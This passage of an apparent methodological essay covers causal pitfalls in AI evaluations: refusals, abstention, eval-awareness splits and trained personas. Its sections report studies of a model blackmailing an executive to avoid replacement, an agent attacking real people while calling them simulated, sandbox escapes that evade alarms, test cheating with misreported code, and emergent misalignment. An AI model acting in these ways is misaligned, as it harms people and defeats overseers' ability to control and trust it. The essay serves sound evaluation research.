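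These results come from one benchmark, one language and one base model. The share is also calculated from fewer answers as a model gets better at abstaining. When Han tried the same analysis on BBQ, the English test that KoBBQ adapts, the base model already abstained on 95.6% of the ambiguous questions. That left 46 to 68 answered questions per version, too few to detect a difference in share of less than about 25 points.

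### Answering less often or answering differently

The change in stereotyped answers can be split into two parts. Let *A* be the share of questions the model answers, *L* the share of those answers that are stereotyped, and *S* the share of all questions that get a stereotyped answer, which Han calls exposure. Then S = A × L. With 0 for the version before training and 1 for the version after,

S₁ − S₀ = A₁L₁ − A₀L₀

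Subtracting and adding A₁L₀ gives

S₁ − S₀ = L₀ × (A₁ − A₀) + A₁ × (L₁ − L₀)

The first term is the change that would result if the answer rate changed but the mix of answers stayed the same. The second is the change in the mix, weighted by the new answer rate. Safety training lowered the answer rate, *A*, from 19.9% to 7.2%, so the first term is about −11.0 points and the second +0.5, for a total of −10.5.

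Han found the same pattern in seventeen comparisons of a trained model with the base model. The first term ranged from −13.4 to +1.5 points, while the second stayed between 0 and +0.45. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had a similar result. In a single run, one compression method raised the answer rate by 3.1 points and exposure by 2.9, with a second term of −0.03.

Han rejects the conclusion that training changed only the model's willingness to answer and not its preferences, because *L₁* and *L₀* describe different sets of questions. In the safety-training case, the second term is positive even though stereotyped answers fell slightly on the 564 questions that both versions answered. A second term of zero wouldn't show that preferences had stayed the same either, because the model could have become more stereotyped on the questions it still answered while abstaining on those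 where it had been most stereotyped before.

The second term is also small partly because *L₀* was 86%, so *L* could rise by at most 14 points. Multiplying that by the answer rate of 7.2% gives a ceiling of 1 point. The split also depends on the choice of weights. Adding and subtracting A₀L₁ instead is equally correct and gives terms of −11.8 and +1.4.

The identity does explain users' exposure. Most of the reduction came from the model answering fewer ambiguous questions, and a lab can report that without knowing anything about the model's preferences.

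### Questions that both versions answer

Principal stratification, which sorted the prompts in the second invented example, puts every question into one of four groups: those both versions would answer, those only the first would answer, those only the second would answer, and those neither would answer. The treatment's effect on the content of the answer is defined only in the first group, because in the others at least one of the two answers doesn't exist. Medical researchers call this problem "truncation by death". *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* gives the example of a patient's quality of life a year after joining a trial, which is undefined for patients who have died.

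Social scientists face this problem in audit experiments, in which they send the same request under different names to test for discrimination. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) reanalyses a study by White, Nathan and Faller, who emailed American election officials to ask how to vote. Officials replied to 70.5% of the emails signed with a non-Latino white name and 64.8% of those signed with a Latino name. The researchers also wanted to know whether the replies to Latino names were less friendly, but friendliness is undefined for officials who didn't reply.

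| Analysis | Effect of a Latino name on friendliness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | −3.5 points | −7.5 to +0.5 |
| All emails, with no reply counted as "not friendly" | −6.1 points | −9.5 to −2.7 |
| Matched pairs of officials who both replied | −5.6 points | −10.4 to −0.7 |
| Bounds for officials who would reply to either name | −66 to +65 points | −73 to +73 |

The first row compares two differently selected groups of officials and doesn't estimate an effect on anyone in particular. The second row is a true effect, but on a combined outcome. By the identity above, nearly 4 of its 6 points come from emails that got no reply rather than from the tone of the replies. The third row uses 719 pairs of similar officials who received different names. It is valid only if every official in those pairs would also have replied to the other name, which nobody can check. The fourth row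 avoids that assumption but provides almost no information.

Conditioning on a reply is common in audit experiments. Coppock finds it in 7 of 20 experiments on legislators and 9 of 29 on employers.

### Bounds from the totals alone

It is often easy to find the questions that both versions of a model answered, because an evaluator can give both the same questions. But a published report may give only totals, or the two versions may have received different questions from the same pool. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to bound the effect in such cases. Lee wanted to know whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and the programme also changed who had a job.

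Suppose two versions of a model each receive 100 questions. The first answers 60, and 30 of those answers are biased. The second answers 80, and 44 of those are biased. The share of biased answers rises from 50% to 55%, a naive difference of 5 points.

Now assume that the second version answers every question that the first one does. Both versions then answer 60 questions, and the second answers 20 extra. We don't know which of its 80 answers are the extra ones, but we can work out the two extremes:

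- If all 20 extra answers are biased, 24 of the other 60 are biased. That is 40%, so the effect on the questions both versions answer is −10 points.
- If none of the 20 is biased, 44 of the other 60 are biased. That is 73%, so the effect is +23 points.

The true effect is between −10 and +23, so the totals don't show whether it is an increase or a decrease. For an outcome on a scale, such as wages, the analyst instead trims the highest or lowest values. The proportion to trim is the difference in answer rates divided by the higher rate, here (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 25%.

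The bounds get narrower as the two answer rates get closer. If the rates are equal and the assumption holds, the naive difference is valid. Lee put the effect of Job Corps on wages 90 weeks after the experiment began at between 4.2% and 4.3%, although about 54% of people had no recorded wage.

This assumption, called *monotonicity*, is that the treatment changes willingness to answer in only one direction. Without it, both versions might answer as few as 40 of the 100 questions, and the effect on those questions could be anywhere from −65 to +75 points. Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin derived these wider bounds in 2003, and the last row of the table on election officials uses them. The bounds are informative only if the two answer rates add up to more than 100%. In the Korean test, the rates were 20% and 7%, so the totals alone don't rule out that the two versions never answered the same question.

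Another kind of worst-case bound, from Horowitz and Manski, covers the effect if both versions had to answer all 100 questions. The first version would then give between 30 and 70 biased answers, depending on the 40 it had skipped, and the second between 44 and 64. The effect would be between −26 and +34 points. Lee applied this method to Job Corps and got a range from about −75% to +80%. The method may still suit a developer who plans to forbid refusals, as long as forbidding them wouldn't change the model's answers to the questions it already answers.

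### Testing the assumption with paired runs

Lee calls monotonicity "fundamentally untestable" when an analyst knows only each person's treatment, outcome and whether the outcome was observed. But an evaluator can test it by giving both versions of a model the same questions and counting those where a switch between answering and not answering went in the direction monotonicity rules out.

In Han's data, monotonicity would mean that the safety-trained version answered only questions that the earlier version had also answered. This is true of all but 11 of its 575 answers. If we had only the totals, assuming monotonicity would only let us bound the effect of safety training between −7 and +32 points. With the paired results, we can check that assumption, and we don't need the bounds because we can calculate the effect directly as −0.5 points on the 564 questions that both versions answered.

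This is straightforward only if a version responds to a question the same way each time. Han turned off random sampling, which makes responses nearly repeatable. With sampling on, a model might answer a question in three runs out of ten, so the question doesn't belong to any one of the four groups. The evaluator can run each question several times in each arm and check whether any question's answer rate moves against the general trend.

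Even small violations of monotonicity can make Lee's bounds exclude the true effect. In an example from *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023), monotonicity holds only approximately and the treatment has zero effect on the cases that would be observed with or without it, but Lee's method gives bounds of 0.02 to 1.46. The paper proposes a version of the bounds that allows for some violations.

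Retraining might also work in different directions on different topics, making a model more willing to discuss pensions and less willing to discuss immigration. *Better Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that monotonicity fails for Job Corps when it is assumed for everyone at once, and requires it only among people with the same background characteristics. An evaluator could likewise assume monotonicity only within each topic, trimming the retrained version's answers on pensions and the old version's on immigration.

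Even the order of the options affects whether a model answers a question. When Han moved the "unknown" option among the three possible positions, the safety-trained model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions. The options should therefore be in the same order for both versions of the model.

*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects to this approach in medicine because it estimates effects for an unknown group of patients, who may be few or may not exist, using assumptions that no real experiment could refute. Paired runs largely solve the problem of unknown membership. The objection about relevance still applies, because the 564 questions are 7% of Han's test and are the ones on which safety training failed to make the model abstain. The effect on them is weak evidence of how the model behaves on the rest.

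### When the refusal is the harm

Abstaining is correct on the ambiguous KoBBQ questions, so an evaluator can reasonably count "unknown" as a good outcome. But if a model helps people of one nationality and refuses to help people of another, the refusals are themselves unequal treatment, and excluding them from the results hides it.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open models about people described as American or North Korean, with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. The other asked what should be done in cases such as a request for housing assistance. Each set produced 360 responses. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused, but Llama 3.1 refused often:

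| Llama 3.1 | Refused, North Korean | Refused, American | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52–3.31) |
| Actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51–2.07) |

The usual filter would discard all 154 refusals. Of Llama's responses about actions, it would leave 27 about Americans and only two about North Koreans, so any comparison of content between the groups would depend on just two responses about North Koreans.

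Kashif and colleagues then scored all the responses, including refusals, with seven instruments: two lists of loaded or hateful words, a toxicity classifier and four judge models. None of the instruments detected the gap in refusals, and several made the treatment of North Koreans look better than when refusals were excluded. On the prompts about feelings, without refusals, the Mistral judge flagged responses about North Koreans as biased 4.96 times as often as those about Americans. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 3.78, because the judge rated almost every refusal as unbiased.

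One word list, HurtLex, seemed to detect the gap only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list. Including the refusals raised its ratio on the same prompts from 0.79 to 1.18, but without the "can" entry the ratio was 0.77.

Kashif and colleagues argue that a better judge wouldn't solve this, because a judge reads one response at a time and the disparity exists only between groups of responses. That seems right, and the remedy is easy, since an evaluator can count the refusals for each group. They recommend reporting those counts next to the bias rate among completed responses. That rate is still conditional on the model answering, so it describes the text that users receive but doesn't isolate the effect of nationality on content.

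Counting only answered questions requires recognising refusals. The original search pattern missed twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because they contained a curly apostrophe in "can't". If these had been missed in the final count, the ratio for actions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. Some responses fall between refusing and answering. On the prompts about feelings, 28 of the 160 scored responses about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI before answering, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues suggest a separate category for these.

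The study shows that this can happen but not how common it is. All the refusals came from one of the three models tested, each with at most 8 billion parameters, and the prompts were designed to provoke bias. North Korea is also an awkward choice of nationality, because a model may refuse out of caution about sanctions rather than prejudice. Kashif and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits.

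### Judges that decline to score

A judge model can also refuse, which leaves a response without a score. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models the same items under two wordings of the instructions and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. The change of wording is the treatment. One task asked which of two passages was more relevant to a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a verdict in 583 of 1,000 calls, refused in 249 and gave an unreadable response in 168. On the same prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

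A script that treated refusals as formatting errors would report that 41.7% of Sonnet's responses were malformed. The correct figure, which excludes refused calls, is 22.4%. Providers flag refusals with different codes, so a script that checks for only one provider's code will report no refusals for the others.

Including refusals in the consistency score distorts it. Counting a refusal as a third verdict makes a judge that refuses everything perfectly consistent, while counting it as disagreement records contradictory verdicts that the judge never gave. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave refusals out of the main score but report how often exactly one of the two wordings drew a refusal. Because they regard refusal as one of the outcomes of rewording, they also report worst-case bounds. For Sonnet on this task, 130 of 500 pairs had no determinate result. Consistency is 0.486 if all of these count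 as disagreements and 0.746 if they all count as agreements.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also recalculated the scores of the three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. No score moved by more than 0.008, so the differences between the judges don't come from scoring different items. This check can't recover the missing verdicts, though. They also don't treat Sonnet's result as evidence about wording, because 33% of its responses were unreadable under one wording and 12% under the other.

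The same problem can arise when a judge compares two versions of a model. If retraining makes a model's medical answers more explicit, the judge may refuse to score more of them. Dropping the unscored responses would then remove more explicit answers from the new version than from the old one. An evaluator should report the judge's refusals separately for each version, and could have people score those responses.

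### Choosing a remedy

The remedies give different results because they measure different things. The table shows their results for the invented case of 100 questions and for Han's safety training.

| Method | Question it answers | Invented case | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count non-answers as an outcome | How often does each version decline? | 40% → 20% | 80.1% → 92.8% |
| Score every question | How often does a user get a biased answer? | +14 points | −10.5 points |
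| Keep questions both versions answered | Where both versions answer, did the answers change? | Needs paired results | −0.5 points |
| Lee bounds | The same, from totals alone | −10 to +23 points | −7 to +32 points |
| Compare shares of answered questions | How do the answers each version chose to give differ? | +5 points | +6.8 points |

Scoring every question is usually the best starting point for deciding whether to release a model. But a model that never answers gets a perfect score, so evaluators should also report the non-answer rate and results on questions that do have an answer. KoBBQ includes such questions, with enough context to settle them. After safety training, the model became much more cautious on ambiguous questions, but its accuracy on the clear ones fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%.

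To find out whether training changed the content of a model's answers, researchers need to compare the two versions on the questions both answered, and should state what fraction of the test those questions make up. Bounds are mainly useful to people who can't get paired results, including readers of someone else's report. If the report gives the answer rate as well as the share among answered questions, the reader can multiply the two to get the overall rate. In the invented example, the reported share rises 5 points, from 50% to 55%, but the overall rate rises 14 points, from 30% (60% × 50%) to 44% (80% × 55%).

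## Results split by what the model says about itself or its situation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators often sort runs by what that reasoning contains. Suppose an agent deletes files it should have left alone in 40% of the runs where it writes "this is only a simulation", and in 10% of the other runs. The evaluator didn't choose which runs would contain that remark, so the gap has at least three possible explanations.

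The remark may change the behaviour. A language model produces each word from the text before it, so a sentence saying that nothing is real can make the deletion more likely:

remark → deletion

Something earlier may cause both. An obviously fake file name could prompt the remark and also make the agent careless:

remark ← fake file name → deletion

Or the model may already have settled on deleting the files, in which case the remark is a justification:

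settled on deletion → remark

All three explanations fit the 30-point gap, but removing the remark would reduce deletions only if the remark itself changes the behaviour. The order of the text doesn't show whether it does, because activity inside the network can favour an act before any words mention it. For example, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) measured a pattern in this activity before the response began, and the pattern predicted whether the response would be malicious.

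### The blackmail study

The best-known split of this kind comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", its term for a model deliberately harming the organisation it works for. The model manages email at a fictional company and reads messages showing that an executive will replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. The scenario was designed to make blackmail look like the only way to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and in 86% when it faced replacement without a goal conflict.

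The researchers then added a notice to the system prompt of a scenario in which the model is threatened with replacement. The notice said that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and instructed it to "first deliberate over whether or not you are in evaluation or deployment". They collected 500 runs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Runs | Runs with blackmail |
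|---|---|---|
| This is a real deployment | 107 (21.4%) | 59 (55.1%) |
| This is an evaluation | 324 (64.8%) | 21 (6.5%) |
| Neither | 69 (13.8%) | Not reported |

The gap is 49 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The split obscures the effect of the notice itself, which reduced blackmail by at least 56 points. With the notice, the overall blackmail rate was between 16% (80 of 500) and 30% (149 of 500), depending on what happened in the 69 undecided runs. Without it, the rate was 86% or 96%, depending on the version of the scenario. This effect is much easier to interpret causally than the 49-point gap, because the researchers chose which runs got the notice, whereas the model produced the statements.

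Anthropic observes that only the runs with a "real" statement reproduced the high default rates, and suggests that models may normally assume their situation is real. That may be right, but the 55% rate in those runs is well below the default 86%. The instruction to deliberate may have made the model more cautious even when it concluded that the scenario was real, or it may have had doubts in some of those runs that it left out of its stated conclusion.

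All three explanations of the gap remain possible. Writing "this is real" might have made the model take the threat of replacement more seriously. If all 500 runs used the same prompt, the prompt can't explain why both the statement and the behavior varied, but the reasoning before the statement could. In some runs, the model might have remarked early on how conveniently the affair and the deadline coincided, which could have led it both to call the scenario a test and not to blackmail the executive. In others, the model might already have been heading towards blackmail and called the situation real because that made the blackmail threat worth sending.

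Anthropic's researchers note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its behaviour, and that it is very difficult to find out what a model "truly believes" without tools for examining its internals. They write that they "cannot be sure of any of these conclusions".

A later incident somewhat supports the idea that such statements can be justifications. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the evaluation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where,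 when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

In these runs, the claim that nothing was real appeared alongside harmful behaviour, whereas in the blackmail study it appeared mostly in runs without blackmail. Discarding every run with such a claim would remove many attacks here and mostly harmless runs from the blackmail study. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

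### What the gap supports about deployment

The 55.1% figure is not an estimate of how often Claude Opus 4 would blackmail people in real use, because deployed agents aren't normally asked whether they are in a test, and their inboxes rarely contain a motive, a secret and a deadline together. Anthropic acknowledges that the scenario forced a choice between failure and harm, and that putting so much relevant information in one place may have made the model more likely to use it. When it published the study, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

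The notice itself probably produced many of the statements. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models in agentic misalignment scenarios and found that most of them almost never said they were being tested. Removing instructions to reflect on their own situation eliminated such statements even in capable models.

Anthropic also suggests that its tests may underestimate how often models would misbehave in less artificial settings. This would follow if stating "this is real" makes the model more likely to blackmail. It would also follow if signs of fakery in the emails cause both the "test" statements and the restraint, because more realistic emails would contain fewer such signs. But if the model says "this is real" to justify what it was already going to do, the gap gives no reason to expect more blackmail in realistic settings.

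Claude Opus 4 did not blackmail the executive in most runs where it called the scenario a test. The gap is therefore evidence against dismissing the study on the grounds that the model was openly playing along with a fiction.

Other evidence shows that models can behave either better or worse in tests than in deployment. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models may refuse a harmful request when they recognise a safety test, but may also comply because they think the task is hypothetical. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they are being tested or scored ("metagaming") heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is measuring.

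A developer can predict behaviour in deployment better by starting from real conversations than by selecting test runs in which the model called the scenario real. OpenAI has tried this by having a new model continue recorded conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares this method with a set of deliberately challenging prompts, and neither requires knowing what the model believed. Forecasts from the recorded conversations got the direction of change right for 12 of the 13 categories of behaviour that changed most, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts.

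### Whether the statement itself matters

Researchers broadly agree that a model's awareness of being tested can affect results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced alignment evaluations. Researchers disagree more about whether the *stated* awareness is what changes the behaviour.

According to bharadwaj's summary, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, by UK AISI and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, finds that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer. It compares OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, two versions of a model that share training data and differ only in some additional training.

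Comparing two such similar versions rules out many alternative explanations, but it can't show on its own that the remarks cause the safer behaviour. The additional training could have made the model both mention tests more often and refuse more often. In that case, the newer version would be just as safe without the remarks. Testing this requires an experiment that inserts or removes them.

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* describes an apparent effect of stated awareness that later disappeared. In 16,000 runs across eight models, its author tested a line telling the model that it was in an evaluation and that safety researchers would review its response. With this line, a Qwen3 model refused harmful requests 22 points more often, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 34 points less often. The author first attributed the Qwen3 increase to the model's remarks about the test:

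evaluation line → remark about the test → refusal

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* then repeated the test on a separate sample under a preregistered analysis plan, and the effect attributed to the remarks was gone. On the prompts behind the original comparison, neither model had mentioned an evaluation. The evaluation line itself still had an effect. In two later samples, it raised Qwen3's refusals by 5.7 and 5.4 points and lowered those of Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.0 and 6.7. Readers could miss this because the post uses the figure of 22 points both for the effect attributed to the remarks and for the total change in Qwen3's refusals.

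A successful replication would not have settled the question either, because new data reduce the risk of a chance finding but do not remove confounding. If openly dangerous requests lead a model both to say it suspects a test and to refuse, then that remark and refusal will be associated in every sample.

The post also reports that six models refused 7.5 to 13 points more often on prompts that human labellers classed as evaluations than on prompts classed as ordinary use. The author acknowledges that the two sets of prompts may differ in length, format and other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the models recognised a test. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under its rule against text written with a language model. The rejection is weak evidence about the data, but the published code and registered plans are a better basis for judging the work than the post's own account.

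*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured models' internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they told the model it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. It averaged the differences in activity between paired prompts and used the result to score how "test-like" the activity was on other prompts. In all six open-weight models, the score at the best-performing layer distinguished benchmark questions from real user requests clearly better than chance.

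They then ran 1,000 benchmark prompts three times each, and a judge model scored each output from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of every model's outputs scored 0. The internal score barely predicted which outputs would mention a test. Its correlations were below 0.19 in every model and layer, and for four of the six models it did no better than a randomly chosen pattern.

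This is good evidence that a model's remarks are a poor guide to the internal signal, though the experimental design partly explains the low correlations. All 1,000 prompts came from one benchmark, so they may not have differed much in how test-like they were, and when nearly all judge scores are 0, there is little variation to predict. The experiments also didn't measure whether the models did anything harmful, so they can't show whether the remarks change behaviour.

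Knowing about a test may also affect closely related models differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative because it comes from a few days' work. Since the information was in the prompt, the result doesn't show whether a model's own remarks about the test matter, but it is a reason not to apply one model's result to the next.

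### When nearly every run mentions the test

Evaluators may not be able to avoid the problem by looking only at runs in which the model never raised the possibility of a test, because recent models may produce hardly any such runs. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技.

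In a test of 500 runs, the other 4% would be 20 runs. Even if none of the 20 contained a harmful act, their true rate could be as high as 14%. Collecting 500 such runs would take 12,500 runs in total.

More runs would not make the 4% typical, though. A run might contain no mention of a test because the agent hit an error and stopped after two steps, or because the task was so easy that it wrote almost no reasoning. Either way, the agent might never have reached the point where it could do harm. The silent runs would then look very safe, but we couldn't tell from that how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

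The problem gets worse when an evaluator compares versions. Suppose an older model mentions that it might be in a test in half its runs, and a newer one does so in 96%. If the evaluator removes those runs, they are comparing a fairly ordinary half of the older model's runs with an unusual 4% of the newer model's. Some of the removed runs may also have considered the idea of a test and rejected it.

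### Personas that training produces

A persona that an evaluator writes into the prompt stays the same when the model changes. But training can also produce a persona, which may then be part of how training affects behaviour.

The clearest example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the original work by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world.

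Marks and colleagues explain this with what they call the persona selection model. In its initial training on a huge body of text, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. Each example in that later training is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who puts security holes into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code shifts the Assistant towards a malicious character, which then behaves badly elsewhere too:

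insecure code → malicious persona → harmful answers on other subjects

If this account is right, the same code should cause less misalignment when the training prompt asks for it, because writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice. When researchers rewrote the training prompts to request insecure code, the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned.

Evidence from inside the networks also supports each arrow. Marks and colleagues describe work in which Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening the feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour. It also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training had drawn on a character the model had already learned.

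*Persona vectors* extends this approach to other traits. To find the vector for a trait such as malice or flattery, Anthropic's researchers take a model's average internal activity when it shows the trait and subtract its average activity when it doesn't. Adding the vector to the activity of two open models made them show the trait. Training the models on mathematics problems with wrong answers made them more malicious, more flattering and more prone to invent facts. Subtracting the vectors after training reduced these traits but also made the models less capable.

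These experiments make it likely that a persona mediates at least some of the effect of training, but they don't show that it mediates all of it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and warn that current methods may find features inherited from early training more easily than those created by later training.

If the persona is a mediator, the statement "the model is harmful only when it is in that persona" can be true but badly misleading, for the same reason as in the first invented example. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in half of the runs where it adopts a malicious persona and never otherwise, and training raises the persona's share of runs from 1% to 30%. The rate of harmful answers rises from 0.5% to 15%, but the statement is equally true before and after training.

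If a judge labels a run's persona malicious because the run contains a threat, the finding that threats occur only in malicious runs follows from the labeling. Measuring a persona vector before the answer begins avoids this circularity, but the measurement is still a post-treatment variable.

### Dropping incoherent answers

Training that makes a model misaligned can also make some of its answers incoherent. Researchers who study emergent misalignment often have a judge score each answer for coherence as well as harm, and exclude answers below some coherence threshold from the misalignment rate. This keeps incoherent answers from counting as either misaligned or good behaviour. But training affects which answers are coherent, so it also affects which answers are counted. As with refusals, one kind of training can have a higher misalignment rate than another among coherent answers but a lower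 rate among all answers, so a reader comparing rates from two studies needs to know which denominator each one used.

Published results contain similar exclusions. When Heidari and colleagues pushed Qwen3-32B's internal activity hard in one direction, the model sometimes returned empty responses, and they left the affected settings out of the average. In one of UK AISI's tests, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what they can reach. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

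That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% is a sensible measure of how well a monitor catches attempts, which the institute wanted to know. To compare how often the models would escape when told to, a reader would also need the earlier models' refusal rates.

### Labels that miss or misread the feature

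This section has so far assumed that the labels are accurate, but a model may behave as if it has recognised a test without writing anything about it. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that this may be common. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe.

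Splitting runs by whether the model mentions the test can understate the effect of recognising it. In an invented example, a model recognises the test in 60 of 100 runs but mentions it in only 20 of those. It behaves harmfully in 5% of the runs where it recognises the test, whether or not it mentions it, and in 50% of the other 40. The 80 runs without a mention include 40 in which it recognised the test and 40 in which it didn't, so their harm rate is (2 + 20) / 80 = 27.5%. The evaluator sees a gap of 22.5 percentage points between runs that mention the test and runs that don't, but recognising the test makes a difference of 45 points.

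If retraining stops the model from mentioning tests and changes nothing else, all 100 runs are silent and 3 + 20 = 23 of them are harmful. An evaluator who compares only silent runs will report that the harm rate fell from 27.5% to 23%, although the overall rate was also 23% before retraining.

Judges also make mistakes, and these matter most when the feature is rare. If 2% of runs really mention a test and the judge wrongly flags 3% of the others, about 60% of the flagged runs will contain no such mention. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt, which limits false alarms but misses ambiguous remarks. It scored only about five of 3,000 outputs from Nemotron3-49B above 0, too few to compare results among them.

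Labeling errors unrelated to the outcome usually shrink the gap between groups, as long as the labels are better than guesses. If the errors depend on the outcome, they can create a gap where none exists. For example, a judge that reads the whole transcript, including the blackmail email, may label vague earlier reasoning as evidence that the model took the scenario seriously. To prevent this, the evaluator can give the judge only the text before the act, without saying which arm it came from, and have people check a sample of its labels from each arm.

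Sometimes a label's definition already includes an effect on behaviour. Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness. cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the definition requires that the model internally treats the situation as a test and also "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". A run in which the model recognised a test but behaved as usual would get a low score.

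The 43% therefore can't show how often awareness changes behaviour when it occurs, or whether it makes the model act better or worse. It also isn't comparable with UK AISI's 96%, which comes from a different test and counts runs in which the same model considered the possibility.

Human readers can also make mistakes, especially when they rely on the model's account of its own work. While checking runs that a grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had reported, and that the differences materially changed what the solution did.

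## Measuring a feature's role by setting it

Setting a feature avoids many of the problems of splitting runs by what the model happened to say. Han tried both approaches to test whether a Korean model trained to write more tersely gave fewer financial warnings because its responses were shorter.

The prompts were about investments. The Korean investment industry's model rules call for warnings, such as a statement that customers may lose their principal. A strict text detector found these warnings in 27.6% of cases before style training and 6.1% after. A looser detector also found a drop of about 22 percentage points. On general prompts, the same training cut the median response from more than 1,300 characters to about 150.

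Han discarded the regression that controlled for observed length, which had reversed the sign of the effect. Such a regression compares responses of equal length, but the two models seldom write equally long responses, so it compares unusually short responses from the original model with unusually long ones from the style-trained model. The original model may be brief when a question is simple, and the style-trained model may write at length when a question is plainly about risk, in which case the regression compares responses to different kinds of question.

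Han therefore set a target length of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters in the system prompt and gave both models the same 192 prompts at each target.

| Assigned length | Effect of style training, looser detector (95% interval) | Strict detector (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −2.0 points (−4.1 to +0.2) | −1.0 (−2.7 to +0.7) |
| 200 characters | +0.7 (−1.6 to +2.9) | −0.3 (−2.3 to +1.6) |
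| 400 characters | −5.1 (−7.8 to −2.5) | −3.3 (−5.3 to −1.3) |
| 800 characters | −5.3 (−8.4 to −2.2) | −4.4 (−7.0 to −2.0) |

Assignment works because every question appears at every target in both arms, so the questions can't differ between the groups being compared. Han also kept responses that missed their target and grouped them by requested length. How far a response misses depends on the model, so grouping by actual length would bring back the original problem. At the 800-character target, the median response was 1,062 characters for the original model and 620 for a model trained to include the warnings, so some of the remaining 3 to 5 points could still be due to length.

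The zeros at 100 and 200 characters are weaker evidence than they look. The narrow intervals suggest that neither model fitted many warnings into so little space, which would leave little gap to find. The results at 400 and 800 characters are more informative because the style-trained model had room for the warnings and came close to the original.

Han still doesn't call length the mediator, because the experiment shows that length is sufficient to reproduce most of the gap, but not that style training removed the warnings by shortening the responses. Training may instead have taught the model to leave out anything that sounds like boilerplate, which would remove the warnings and shorten the responses as a by-product. A request for 800 characters could then bring the boilerplate back.

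By contrast, the model trained to include warnings beat the original by 60 to 82 points at every assigned length, so longer responses can't explain its advantage. Han discloses that the stored records can't be used to confirm which model produced which responses, a weakness that affects all the warning results.

### Testing with the feature free and with it fixed

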